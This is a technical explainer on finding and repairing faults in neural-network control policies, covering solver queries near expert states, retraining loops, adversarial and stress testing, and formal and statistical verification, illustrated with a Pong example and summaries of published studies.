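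In a deterministic environment, a failed run that starts in a safe state contains exactly one fault, because no action can lead from an unsafe state back to a safe one. If the environment is random, a run can return to a safe state by chance, so it can contain several faults.

Jain and colleagues tested neural network policies on puzzles, transport tasks and control problems such as balancing a pole. In one task, a truck had to avoid driving off the end of a line, and its attempts to accelerate or brake sometimes failed. The TarjanSafe algorithm found at least one fault in 86% of the failed runs, and almost always exactly one. The other 14% may include runs that no policy could have saved and runs where the search reached its limits. The algorithms classified most individual states in a fraction of a second.

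A stricter test was whether changing the policy's action only once in a run would avoid the failure, which would suggest a very simple repair. One change was not enough for a considerable share of the avoidable failures.

TarjanSafe can be very slow because it may re-examine a state on every path that leads to it. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) describes a family of tasks in which 62 states produce more than a billion paths. The paper's new algorithm, iPI, avoids this repetition and classified almost all the states in the paper's tests within a second. It was much faster than TarjanSafe at recognising safe states in a version of Flappy Bird.

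In the Pong example, we can find the fault by hand. The table shows what the policy does from the hit onward, starting with the ball ten steps away, and how many steps the paddle would need to get into position at full speed.

| Wrong moves so far | x | Steps left | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 10 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 9 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 6 | 6 |
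| 5 | 0.77 | 5 | 7 |

The paddle can still recover after four wrong moves but not after five, so the fifth move is the fault. The policy makes that move at x = 0.67, far outside the radius of 0.1 that the solver searched around x = 0.2. The solver returned x = 0.3, a risky state where the policy's move is wrong but recoverable.

If the ball is three steps away when x = 0.3, the first wrong move is the fault, because it leaves two steps when the paddle needs three. This policy doesn't receive the ball's distance, so its input and output are the same in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, the tester has to run the hit with the ball at several distances.

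## Using the states to retrain the policy

A state where the policy acts wrongly can become a training example. The loop has five steps:

1. Query the policy around the chosen expert states and collect the edge cases.
2. Find the correct action for each one.
3. Add these states and actions to the existing training data.
4. Retrain the policy on all the data.
5. Query the new policy and start again.

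An unsat result applies only to the weights in the query. Retraining changes the weights, so in step 5 the tester has to repeat every query, including the ones that were unsat before. The loop ends when every query is unsat or the budget runs out. The queries may never all be unsat in the same round, because correcting the policy in one place can cause an error in another.

The tester should discard solver artefacts and impossible states before retraining. Legitimate switches can stay, because they show the network exactly where the action should change, but only if their labels are right. (A label is the action that the training data gives for a state.)

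### How the label changes the result

The small Pong policy outputs u = h₁ − 20h₂ and moves the paddle the wrong way at x = 0.3. Suppose retraining can change only the 20, which we call w. At x = 0.3, h₁ is 0.3 and h₂ is 0.05, so the speed u is 0.3 − 0.05w. The table compares two labels and a penalty.

| What the tester supplies at x = 0.3 | New w | Speed above x = 0.25 | Moves the wrong way when |
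|---|---|---|---|
| The expert's action at that state, 0.3 | 0 | x | Never |
| The expert's action at the expert state, 0.2 | 2 | 0.5 − x | x > 0.5 |
| A penalty for moving down | 6 or less | 1.5 − 5x, if w = 6 | x > 0.3, if w = 6 |

The original query, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, is now unsatisfiable in all three cases. But only training on the expert's action at the found state produces a policy that matches the expert whenever the ball is above the middle of the paddle.

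Copying the label from the expert state assumes that the expert would do the same thing in both places. Here the copied label is wrong by only 0.1, yet the new policy moves the paddle away from any ball more than 0.5 above its middle. Running the simulator from x = 0.3 doesn't reveal this, because the paddle still hits a ball that starts ten steps away. Its middle gets to within 0.112 of the ball, and the paddle extends 0.12 on either side. More searches for sharp changes don't reveal it either, because the speed never changes by more than 0.1 within a distance of 0.1. The tester would have to compare the policy with the expert to find the error.

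With a penalty, training can stop as soon as the paddle no longer moves down at x = 0.3, which happens at w = 6. The paddle then stays still at x = 0.3 and moves down for any higher ball.

A real network has far more weights, and its training data would probably include some of these higher balls, so the damage would usually be smaller. Still, an unsat result after retraining doesn't show that the labels were right.

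### Labels from experts, planners and model checkers

The best label is the action a reliable expert would take at the found state. An expert controller can provide thousands of these labels, more than a human could. Clavière, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Trajectory Tracking Control for Robotic Vehicles Using Counterexample Guided Training*, used a model predictive controller to label states for small networks that steered simulated cars and quadrotors along a fixed path. They searched for failures with gradients and random starts instead of an SMT solver. A run failed if the vehicle strayed too far from the path or headed the wrong way. The controller then labeled states on the failed runs with its own actions, and the researchers kept the states where the network's action was far from the controller's.

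Training started with 200 examples for the car and 100 for the quadrotor, and each round added half as many again. In 44 of 50 tasks, the loop reached a network for which the search found no more failures, though this does not prove that none exist. Forty of these 44 tasks took five rounds or fewer. The remaining six of the 50 had not finished after 25 rounds. Five of those six were car tasks whose networks had only three or four neurons in the first layer. Some of these networks may have been too small to represent a good policy, in which case more data would not have helped.

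Where no expert controller exists, a tree search can find a good action, as in the Galois project, but the policy will copy any mistakes the search makes. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (Chakraborty, Busatto-Gaston and colleagues, 2023) measured this in Frozen Lake, a game in which a robot must cross a slippery grid to a target while avoiding holes. One network copied a tree search, and another copied a probabilistic model checker, a program that calculates the exact chance of success by analysing every state in a model of the game. The tree search won 77% of games and its copy won 69%. The model checker won 93% and its copy won 81%, which was more than the tree search itself.

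Exact labels are available only for small models. The model checker, Storm, can handle about 10⁸ states, but the researchers' version of Pac-Man has about 10¹⁶. The food doesn't affect whether a ghost can catch Pac-Man, so the researchers ignored it, which left about 10⁷ states. They then used Storm to calculate the best chance of surviving the next eight steps for each possible move, and trained a network to predict these chances. In each round, they played 4,000 games with the current network and added to the training data the states where any prediction was off by more than 0.2.

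The share of games in which Pac-Man survived for 300 steps rose from 9% in the first round to 58% in the fifth, then levelled off. With Storm's choices it was 70%. A network trained on randomly generated states survived in only 18% of games, although it had as many examples as the final network in the loop. The source of the training states therefore matters a great deal. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from picking states where the network was wrong, because those states also came from actual play and the random ones did not. Generating the data and training the networks took 9,000 hours of processor time.

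A model checker can also provide a whole expert trajectory. If the tester asks it to prove that the goal is unreachable from some state, any counterexample is a route to the goal. A group at Bar-Ilan University has built model checking into training in several papers. Raviv, Bronshtein and colleagues, in *Learning Through Imitation by Using Formal Verification*, treated formal methods as experts that identify weaknesses in a learned model and improve it. *Prediction and Control of Stochastic Agents Using Formal Methods* (2023) applied the idea to randomness in Frozen Lake. At intervals during training, a model checker tested whether the policy's preferred actions always led to the goal, and if they did not, its counterexample became an expert trajectory. Without these trajectories, the chance of reaching the goal was almost zero on grids of 10 × 10 and 20 × 20. With them it was much higher,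 especially when the randomness was low. (The paper cites the Galois report under the hardware-security title from the faulty citation.)

Raviv, Vistuch and colleagues (2026) moved on to neural networks in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Formal Verification*. They tested on Frozen Lake and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Counterexamples from the verifier cut the number of training episodes (runs of the task from start to finish) by up to 70%. The typical saving was smaller, and counting episodes leaves out the time the verifier needs.

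### A penalty in place of an action

*Introspection Learning* describes its retraining loop in much more detail than the Galois abstract does. It has no expert trajectories, and it uses queries to find undesirable actions in chosen regions instead of sharp changes in the policy's actions near an expert state. It penalises the wrong action, so it doesn't need to be given the correct one.

The main experiment used the moon lander described earlier, from the game Lunar Lander. An action counted as bad if it moved the craft further from the landing zone. The state consists of the craft's position, velocity, angle and angular velocity, and whether each of its two legs is touching the ground. The network had two layers of 32 tanh units and scored each of four actions. Training used DDQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm that stores past experience in a replay buffer and repeatedly learns from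 samples of it.

Every 100 episodes, Serrano and Warren paused training and used dReal to search for states where the network preferred a bad action. They added each state it found to the replay buffer, as if the craft had taken the bad action and the episode had ended there with a reward of −100. They permanently stopped the searches once the average reward over the last 100 episodes passed a threshold.

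Normally the network learns to predict, for each action, roughly

r + γ × (the best score at the next state),

where r is the immediate reward and γ is the discount factor. For a found state, the target is just −100. This lowers the score of the bad action but doesn't say which of the other three is right, so the network still has to learn that from experience.

The paper proves that a penalty leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged if no optimal policy ever takes a penalised action. An edge case at a legitimate switch breaks this condition because the flagged action is the right one there. The proof also sets the penalty one point below the worst total reward that could follow the bad action, so a fixed penalty of −100 may be too mild. If every other action in a state is worth −150, an action with a penalty of −100 will look like the best choice.

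Lunar Lander counts as solved when the average reward over 100 episodes reaches 200. Over 20 runs, the method solved it in 893 episodes on average. Plain DDQN, also averaged over 20 runs, did not solve it within the limit of 500,000 time steps. Plain DDQN can solve the game with other training settings, so this comparison may overstate the method's advantage.

Serrano and Warren also saved the networks at four points during training and queried them with a ten-second limit per query. Here, sat means the network takes a bad action somewhere in the region.

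| Queries | Training method | Unsat | Sat | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Also used in training | Plain DDQN | 6.3% | 68.1% | 25.6% |
| Also used in training | With introspection | 24.0% | 42.1% | 34.0% |
| A different selection | Plain DDQN | 83.3% | 1.4% | 15.3% |
| A different selection | With introspection | 85.3% | 0.6% | 14.2% |

On the queries also used in training, the share of sat results fell by 26 percentage points. Timeouts rose by about a third of that amount, and some of the queries that timed out may also have bad actions that the solver did not find. The share of sat results fell in 14 of the 20 pairs of runs, rose in three and stayed the same in three. Most of the percentages for single runs are multiples of 25, which suggests that all the queries at a given point in training often had the same result. If so, there is less independent evidence than the number of queries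 implies.

In a smaller experiment, the method improved safety much more than learning speed. An agent had to walk along the edge of a cliff, and the researchers could check the few relevant states without a solver. They counted how often during training the policy would have stepped off the cliff from one of these states. The average was 112 with the method and 29,501 without it. The number of episodes needed to solve the task fell only from 229 to 208.

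Solver calls slow down training, and Serrano and Warren limited each call to five seconds. *Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues, 2025) uses sampling to estimate how much a policy violates its safety properties, with a probabilistic guarantee on the estimate. Agents trained with these estimates entered fewer unsafe states.

### Starting training runs from the found states

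In reinforcement learning, the tester can also start some training episodes from the found states and use only the ordinary reward, with no label or penalty. This method requires a simulator that can start from any state. It also trains the policy's later actions, which matters when the found state is recoverable and the decisive mistake comes several steps later, as in the Pong example.

In *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, Eniser, Lin and colleagues tried retraining with states from a fuzzer, a program that generates many test cases. The fuzzer produced pairs of states, one easier than the other, where any solution to the harder state also worked for the easier one. The easier state counted as a bug if the policy got less reward from it than from the harder state in every trial.

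A training run then started from a known bug with probability α(1 − Δ), where Δ is the average change in reward from one run to the next, as a fraction of the highest reward. α was 0.5 in most tasks. With α = 0.5 and Δ = 0.2, 40% of runs would start from known bugs. When rewards fluctuate more, this probability falls and more runs start from ordinary states.

The researchers compared this with standard training on six simulated tasks, with five training runs for each method. The number of bugs clearly fell in Lunar Lander and a highway driving task, fell slightly in two others, and didn't change consistently in the other two. Policies with high rewards became slightly rarer. The bug counts came from the same pool of states that supplied the new starting points, so they don't measure how well the improvement carries over to other states.

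### How many neighbouring states to add

Suppose the training data contains 10,000 recorded states, and the tester adds one edge case where the policy's action is wrong by 1. Training usually minimises the average squared error, and the new state adds only about 0.0001 to that average, as much as an error of 0.01 at every state. Training may therefore leave the edge case uncorrected. If the tester adds 100 neighbouring states that are also wrong by 1, they add about 0.01, as much as an error of 0.1 at every state.

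The tester can sample these neighbours from the region of edge cases around the solver's solution, such as the interval from 0.279 to 0.3 in the Pong example. If the expert is fast, it should label each neighbour separately. Otherwise the tester can reuse one label for states within a short distance r of each other, since the expert's action changes by at most Lr over that distance. With L = 1 and r = 0.02, the reused labels are wrong by at most 0.02.

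In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) added several points near each counterexample so that the network would behave smoothly across the neighbourhood instead of fitting a single point. For the same reason, they kept each change to the weights small by retraining with a learning rate of 0.0001, a fiftieth of the initial rate.

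Their controller, a network with two hidden layers of 20 ReLUs, steered a simulated spacecraft to dock with another craft. They trained it together with a certificate, a second network that assigns a number to every state. The number must start at or below a fixed limit, fall by at least a set amount at each step until the craft docks, and be above the limit in every unsafe state. If these rules hold, the craft must eventually dock and can never become unsafe. Marabou searched for states that broke the rules. The researchers didn't need to know the correct action in those states, because the training loss measured how badly each state broke the rules.

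The loop ran until Marabou found no more counterexamples, which amounts to a proof, or until 12 hours had passed. All five attempts succeeded when the craft started up to 2 metres away in each direction, taking two hours on average, but none succeeded at 4 metres. The successes relied on a simplification that fixed the certificate's value in the docking area and in the unsafe states. Without it, only one of 25 attempts succeeded, on the easiest task. To prove safe docking from greater distances, the researchers divided the journey into stages, each with its own controller and certificate. Five stages extended the range to 11 metres, and the proof took a little under six hours.

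### Changing the policy as little as possible

Retraining can change every weight in a network without guaranteeing that the policy will act differently at the listed states. In *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, Cascioli, Jain and colleagues developed a repair method that guarantees this change for policies made of decision trees instead of neural networks. In each tree, a state leads to one leaf, which holds a score for every action. The policy adds up each action's scores across all the trees and takes the action with the highest total.

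The method starts from a list of faults, which are actions that can take the system from a safe state to an unsafe one. A mixed-integer solver finds the smallest total change to the leaf scores that gives another action the highest score in each listed state. If accelerating scores 0.7 and braking 0.6 in a state where accelerating is a fault, a total change of just over 0.1 is enough. The change also affects other states that reach the same leaves, so it can correct faults that are not on the list. If the listed states share all their leaves and every action is a fault in at least one of them, no change to the scores can correct all the faults, so the method adds a tree that separates the states.

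For comparison, the researchers tried changing the policy's action only at the listed states. The table gives the share of starting states from which the policy was unsafe and the share of runs that reached the goal.

| Task | Unsafe before | Unsafe after repair | Unsafe after narrow fix | Goal before | Goal after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 4.9% | 0% | 4.9% | 95.1% | 100% |
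| Following a car | 22.4% | 0% | 22.4% | 77.6% | 100% |
| Truck on a one-way line | 100% | 1.2% | 95.3% | 0% | 98.8% |
| Stacking blocks | 1.3% | 0% | 0.9% | 91.8% | 37.3% |

The narrow fix had no measurable effect on the ball or the car, even though it covered 531 faults in one and 2,224 in the other. In a continuous system, a new run almost never passes through exactly the same state, so a correction has to cover nearby states too. This result is good evidence for adding neighbouring states when retraining a neural network.

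In the block-stacking task, the repaired policy became safe but often cycled without finishing. The solver had minimised the change in the scores, but even a small change in the scores can greatly alter what the policy does. In six tasks, a verifier then proved that the repaired policy was safe. Neural networks are harder to repair this way because any weight may influence the action at any state.

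### How retraining goes wrong

A policy that overfits to the queried regions does well on old queries but improves little on new ones. In *Introspection Learning*, for example, sat results fell by 26 points on queries also used in training and by less than one point on the others. Only 1.4% of those others were sat to begin with, however, so there was little room for improvement. To detect overfitting, the tester can set aside some expert states, never train on edge cases found near them, and query them after every round. The risk is greater when there are few distinct failures to learn from, so Eniser and colleagues lowered α to 0.35 in one task.

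Retraining can also undo earlier learning, which researchers call forgetting. Queries that were unsat become sat again, or the policy gets worse from ordinary starting states. In Lunar Lander, the networks trained with introspection had more unsat results early in training than at the end. Serrano and Warren think this probably happened because the queries stopped once the reward was high enough. The final policies landed well, so they suspect that the craft no longer visited the forgotten regions. Eniser and colleagues describe a worse case for hard tasks, where training on bugs makes the policy forget the ordinary task and then go back and forth without improving. Clavière and colleagues kept all the old examples in every round because training only on counterexamples would probably have made the network forget its correct behaviour elsewhere.

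Wrong labels do the most harm where the correct action really does change abruptly between nearby states. Suppose the vehicle has to pass an obstacle on the left or the right, with −1 meaning left and 1 meaning right. The expert steers left at a state just left of the centre line. The solver finds a state just right of the line where the policy steers right, and the tester wrongly copies the expert's label of −1 to it. If the recordings also contain a nearby state labelled 1, the network is trained to fit both labels. For an output a, the squared error (a + 1)² + (a − 1)² is smallest at a = 0, which steers the vehicle straight into the obstacle. The warning signs are a training error that stays high around one place and edge cases that keep appearing there in each round. Asking the expert to label the found state avoids the problem.

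A failure can also move just outside the search radius. In the Pong example, the penalty moves the nearest edge case from x = 0.279 to x = 0.36. The query around x = 0.2 is then unsat for ε = 0.1 but sat for ε = 0.2. The tester can detect this by comparing the smallest radius that contains an edge case before and after retraining, or by querying the new policy at a larger radius than the one used to collect the training states.

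## What the search misses and how other searches compare

A policy can pass many ordinary test runs and still act wrongly in states that a solver finds. In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) tested 25 agents in Jumping World, a grid on which an agent moves one cell at a time towards a target and must avoid randomly placed obstacles. The agents had eight inputs: their own position (with some noise), four sensors for obstacles in the neighbouring cells, and the target's position. Each agent made about 120,000 moves over 500 runs without a collision. In the 5–9% of runs that failed, the agent got stuck in an endless loop.

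The researchers then used ProVe, a branch-and-bound verifier, to search for inputs where the agent would move towards an obstacle that its sensors reported. Every agent had such inputs, which made up 0.05% to 0.09% of those searched. When the agents started near them, they collided in 1.1% to 2.1% of runs. The effect was much larger for a simulated wheeled robot with 17 input variables, whose collision rate rose from 1% to 2% in ordinary runs to between 17% and 23% near such inputs.

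Random sampling of the inputs could find these violations. At a share of 0.05%, 10,000 random inputs would include about five. The ordinary runs probably missed them because the agents seldom reached those states, which is a weakness of testing a policy only in the states it usually reaches.

Random sampling misses faults that are confined to a narrow range of many features at once. Suppose eight features each run from 0 to 1, and the policy fails only when all eight are above 0.9. A random state meets this condition with probability 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million, so a million samples have only a 1% chance of finding the fault. A solver can rule out whole regions. If its bounds show that the policy cannot fail while the first feature is below 0.9, it discards 90% of the space in one step, and seven more such steps leave only the faulty corner. Bounds on real networks are rarely this neat, but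 the solver uses them in the same way.

Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) compared the solver Marabou with random sampling in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*. Their network steered a simulated aircraft along a taxiway using an 8 × 16 pixel greyscale image taken once per second. Each pixel could change by up to 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. The changes found with Marabou could push the aircraft more than 10 metres off the centre line. Using the best of 5,000 random changes at each step took about as long but never pushed the aircraft more than 5 metres off.

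A rough calculation explains the difference. Suppose all 128 pixels matter equally and the network is linear near the image. The most damaging change moves every pixel by the full allowed amount in its harmful direction. In a random change, most of the pixels' effects cancel out. If each pixel's change is drawn uniformly from the allowed range, the most damaging of 5,000 random changes has only about a fifth of the maximum effect.

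### Five blind spots

The solver searches only the boxes it is given. If a state has eight features that run from 0 to 1 and each box has a radius of 0.1, the volume of a box is 0.2⁸, or 0.00000256. A thousand boxes therefore fill at most 0.26% of the space, and less if they overlap. Filling all of it would take at least 390,625 boxes.

Coverage is better measured by running the policy and finding what share of the states it visits are within the radius of a tested expert state. Measuring by volume makes coverage look worse than it is, because most systems use only a small part of the state space. If 70% of the visited states are within the radius, the search did not cover the other 30%. Even a share of 100% would leave out states that ordinary runs rarely reach, and Jumping World's violations were probably in such states.

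Violations found in one network are also a poor test of a new one. When Corsi and colleagues started four other wheeled-robot networks near the first network's violations, the robots collided in only 1–3% of runs, about as often as usual. In Jumping World, the unsafe regions moved considerably between copies of the same agent saved 20 training updates apart.

**Smooth mistakes.** As the paddle that never moves showed, a policy can be wrong without changing its action sharply. The earlier calculation gave the least error that a hit implies, and the same three terms give the greatest error that an unsat result allows. If no state within the radius ε changes the policy's action by δ or more, then at every state s′ in the box

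|π(s′) − π_E(s′)| < δ + η + Lε.

With δ = 0.5, η = 0.05, L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the limit on the error is 0.65, almost a third of an action range from −1 to 1. To guarantee an error below 0.2, the tester would need δ = 0.05. But the expert's own action may change by 0.1 within the radius, which is more than this δ, so even a perfect copy of the expert could produce hits.

The search misses mistakes that the policy shares with the expert. Suppose an expert driver always follows the car in front too closely, and the policy learns to do the same. The policy's actions match the recordings and change smoothly, so the search finds nothing. To catch this, the tester has to define harm independently of the expert, for example as a gap of less than two seconds to the car in front.

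The query examines one decision at a time, so it misses small errors that add up. If a policy steers an aircraft 2 centimetres too far left at every step and never corrects the drift, the aircraft is 10 metres off course after 500 steps, even though no single action is wrong enough to count as an edge case. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe over a long run.

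Two images of almost the same scene can be far apart in pixel distance. If a chequered floor shifts by the width of one square, every black pixel turns white and every white pixel turns black. The maximum-norm distance is then 1, the largest possible, so a search with a radius of 0.035 would miss the shifted image. Julian and colleagues note that real taxiways have skid marks, paint spots and reflective puddles, which can change a few pixels by a large amount, whereas their search changed all the pixels slightly. They suggest adding such marks to future tests.

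### Gradient attacks and fuzzing

A gradient attack calculates how the policy's action responds to each feature, then moves the state in the direction that changes the action most, without leaving the box. It takes much less computation than a solver but can move the state the wrong way. In the small Pong policy, the speed at the expert state x = 0.2 rises with x. An attack meant to make the paddle move down therefore lowers x until it reaches 0.1, where the speed is still 0.1. The edge cases are on the other side of the expert state, from x = 0.279 upwards.

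The attack finds these states only if it starts above x = 0.25. A random start between 0.1 and 0.3 is above 0.25 a quarter of the time, so ten random starts all miss with a probability of about 6%. An SMT solver is guaranteed to find them if it finishes.

Other methods search for whole runs that fail. *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data* (Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs only a simulator that reports the reward and whether a run broke a safety rule. It first finds a successful run by trying actions in turn and backing up whenever one leads to an unsafe state. The points where it had to back up are dangerous, because some continuations from there are safe and others are not. The method then runs the policy from these points and records its failures.

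Like the Galois project, this method generates its own expert trajectory and tests the policy near it. But it picks places where a mistake can be fatal, and the failures it finds happen in the simulator, so they don't need the checks that a solver's results require.

A fuzzer then varies the successful run by inserting, replacing and removing actions, and keeps the variants that earn high rewards or reach new states. Tappler and colleagues used these variants as demonstrations for training and repair. In Super Mario Bros. and grid navigation tasks, retraining on demonstrations near the failures fixed most of the unsafe behaviour the tests had found. Training longer without the repair did not make the policies safer.

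### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely way for a system to fail. The learner controls disturbances in the environment and loses more reward for unlikely disturbances than for likely ones. If a run ends without a failure, the learner also receives a large penalty that grows with the distance from failure, so it can use unsuccessful runs to tell whether it is getting closer.

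Julian and colleagues used this method for the taxiing aircraft. The learner chose only the strength of the disturbance and whether to push the aircraft left or right, and Marabou computed the pixel changes with the greatest effect on the rudder. The search would have been far too large if the learner had chosen a value for each of 128 pixels at every step.

In 400 ordinary runs, the aircraft was never much more than a metre from the centre line after 20 seconds. Using a tree search with full-strength disturbances, the researchers found no failure for pixel changes of 0.027, but changes of 0.028 drove the aircraft off the taxiway in 26 steps, and changes of 0.04 did so in 11. The 11-step failure was also more likely under their model of the disturbances, even though each disturbance was larger.

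At 0.035, pushing the aircraft left at every step was not enough. The search found that the attack had to turn the aircraft right first and then sharply left, which single-step queries would not reveal. The images suggested that this worked because the network was easier to mislead when the aircraft crossed the centre line between two painted dashes. When the researchers replayed the attack from other points along the taxiway, the aircraft reached the edge only if it crossed in one of these gaps.

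The tree searches took one to six hours. The search at 0.027 found no failure, but it tried only some of the possible sequences, so a failure may still exist.

### The least noise that causes a failure

*Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems* introduces a search that does give a proof. It finds the smallest sensor error that can lead a policy from a given starting state to a failure. The search builds a tree in which each branch is an action. For each branch, it uses a network verifier and bisection to find how large an error is needed to make the policy choose that action. This error size is the smallest radius R(δ) from earlier, calculated at every step of a run.

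The noise a route to failure requires is the largest sensor error at any of its steps. If one route requires errors of 0.2% and 0.9% of the sensors' ranges, and another requires 0.5% and 0.6%, the second requires less noise, because sensors accurate to within 0.6% can still cause it. The search always extends the route that has required the least noise so far, so the first failure it reaches is the one that requires the least noise overall.

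For a policy that balances a pole on a cart, an error of 1.6% was enough to cause a failure within 15 steps. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning first succeeded at 1.65%, but needed 2.5% to succeed in all 50 trials. Two gradient-based attacks first succeeded at 13.2% and 14.7%, so a tester who relied on them would have thought the policy was about eight times as tolerant of noise as it was.

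Across four systems, none of the failures that required the least noise came from an error at a single step. For two aircraft controllers, most of these failures involved errors in more than 75% of the steps. A larger error at one step might also have been enough, but the result shows that small, repeated errors matter. The method works only for policies that choose from a list of actions, and its search tree becomes too large if the list or the run is long.

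### Proofs about whole runs

Multi-step verification covers a whole set of starting states and needs equations for the environment as well as the network. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, applied it to VerticalCAS, a system of nine small networks that advises a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They allowed three possible accelerations in response to each piece of advice, so six steps produce 3⁶ = 729 sequences, and they wrote a separate mixed-integer problem for each.

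When the aircraft began by descending at 19.5 feet per second, they proved that it stayed more than 100 feet above or below the other one at each of the next six steps. The time needed grew quickly:

| Steps ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in seconds | 0.6 | 2.9 | 10.7 | 39.6 | 145.6 | 797.4 |

At a descent of 22.5 feet per second, they found a run that broke the 100-foot limit at the third step, although the network had advised the pilot to climb at every step. The aircraft were still 22 seconds from meeting horizontally, so this was not yet a near collision. The advice in this run was consistent and sensible, and the danger came from the aircraft's slow response.

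No algorithm can answer such questions for every system if the number of steps is unlimited. Akintunde and colleagues prove this by making a system imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. The digits of two real numbers can store the tape, with one number for each side of the machine's reading head. A ReLU network can then carry out each step of the machine, because each step is a piecewise-linear function of those numbers. The system reaches a chosen state exactly when the machine halts, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it halts.

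A solver can still prove some properties of a particular policy's endless runs. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) did this in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* for a version of the internet controller Aurora with 30 inputs and 48 ReLUs. One property was that if network conditions stay excellent, Aurora eventually raises its sending rate. They used the solver to search for k consecutive steps, starting from any state, with excellent conditions and no increase. If no such sequence exists, Aurora can never go k steps in excellent conditions without an increase, however long it runs.

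This method, a form of k-induction, proved the property with k = 2 in a few seconds. Proving the opposite property, that Aurora eventually lowers its rate in poor conditions, took k = 5 and about four and a half hours. A sat result would be inconclusive, because the sequence might start from a state that Aurora never reaches. The tester could then try a larger k, but there may be no k that works.

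### Confidence from random runs

Statistical model checking uses random runs to put an upper limit on the probability of failure. If a policy fails with probability p, the chance that N independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 0.6% and N = 500, this is about 5%. Each Jumping World agent completed 500 runs without a collision, so, with 95% confidence, it collides in fewer than 0.6% of such runs. The violations that ProVe found are compatible with this limit. Lowering the limit to 0.01% with 99% confidence would require about 46,000 runs without a collision.

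*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) builds this check into training. Its algorithm improves a policy by evolutionary search, tests it on random scenarios, and uses any failures to guide further training. It stops when the policy passes enough scenarios for the chosen limit and confidence level. One policy trained this way controls a simulated walking figure in Humanoid, which is among the hardest standard control tasks. Its certificate covers never falling and earning a total reward of at least 12,240. In the paper's tests, published policies from a widely used collection generally failed to meet any safety guarantee.

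The number of runs needed does not depend on the size of the network, so the method suits policies too large for a solver. Its guarantee applies only to the mix of starting states and disturbances in the simulator. If an attacker can choose the conditions, or if difficult conditions are more common in the real world than in the simulator, the true failure rate may be far above the guaranteed limit.

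### Where verification stands in 2026

In their survey, Marzari and colleagues describe tools for checking single decisions as the most mature part of the field. Multi-step verification tools are hard to compare because they have no standard benchmarks. The survey also covers a newer approach that maps all the inputs in a region where a policy breaks a rule. For one aircraft advice network, an exact map took 6,352 seconds, while a method called RF-ProVe covered 90.5% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. A tester can use such a map to see how large a problem is and where to collect more training data, which isn't possible from a single state found by a search.

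Policies with memory are harder to verify because their actions depend on past inputs. The solver may return a memory state that no real sequence of inputs could produce, and ruling out all such states is an open problem.

Large robot policies are mostly beyond current verifiers. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, many tools accept only shallow or moderately deep networks with piecewise-linear activations, while leading robot policies increasingly use transformers and diffusion models. A transformer weights the parts of its input by multiplying calculated values together, so it does not split into linear pieces as a ReLU network does. A diffusion policy starts from random noise and refines it into an action over several passes through a network, so a query about one action would have to encode every pass. Researchers have begun to adapt verifiers to both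 designs.

The survey finds that searches for failures currently scale better to realistic robots than proofs do and need fewer assumptions. Developers have also used run-time monitors on real robots with one or two arms. A monitor checks the policy while it runs and can stop it when something looks wrong, but this helps only if stopping is safe.

### Choosing a search

| Search | What it needs | What it finds | What it shows if it finds nothing |
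|---|---|---|---|
| Solver near expert states | Network weights, expert states | A sharp change of action | No such change in the boxes searched |
| Gradient attack | Network gradients | A sharp change of action | No proof |
| Fuzzing or search-based testing | A simulator | A failed run | No proof |
| Adaptive stress testing | A simulator, a model of likely disturbances | A likely failed run | No proof |
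| Least-noise search | Network weights, a simulator, a short list of actions | The failed run that needs the least sensor error | Safety from one start, up to a set error and number of steps |
| Multi-step verification | Network weights, equations for the environment | A failed run | Safety for a set number of steps, or sometimes for ever |
| Statistical model checking | A simulator with realistic conditions | Failed random runs | A limit on the failure rate, with a stated confidence |

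For a small policy trained on expert recordings, it makes sense to start with a gradient attack from several random points around each expert state, then run the solver only on the states where the attack found nothing. If the tester has a simulator, search-based testing should run alongside this, because it can find mistakes where the policy's action changes smoothly and errors that build up over many steps.

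When sensor noise is the main concern and the policy chooses from a few actions, the least-noise search gives a figure that an engineer can compare directly with the sensor's specification. Multi-step verification is worth the extra work if the environment has simple equations and a failure would happen within a few steps. For longer runs, k-induction may work if the property involves only the last few steps.

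Tests of a policy that uses camera images need disturbances that resemble real ones, such as shadows, glare and dirt on the lens. Adaptive stress testing can search for harmful combinations of these if the simulator can render them. For a large transformer or diffusion policy, the practical choice is search-based testing to find failures, followed by statistical model checking on fresh random runs to estimate how often the policy fails.
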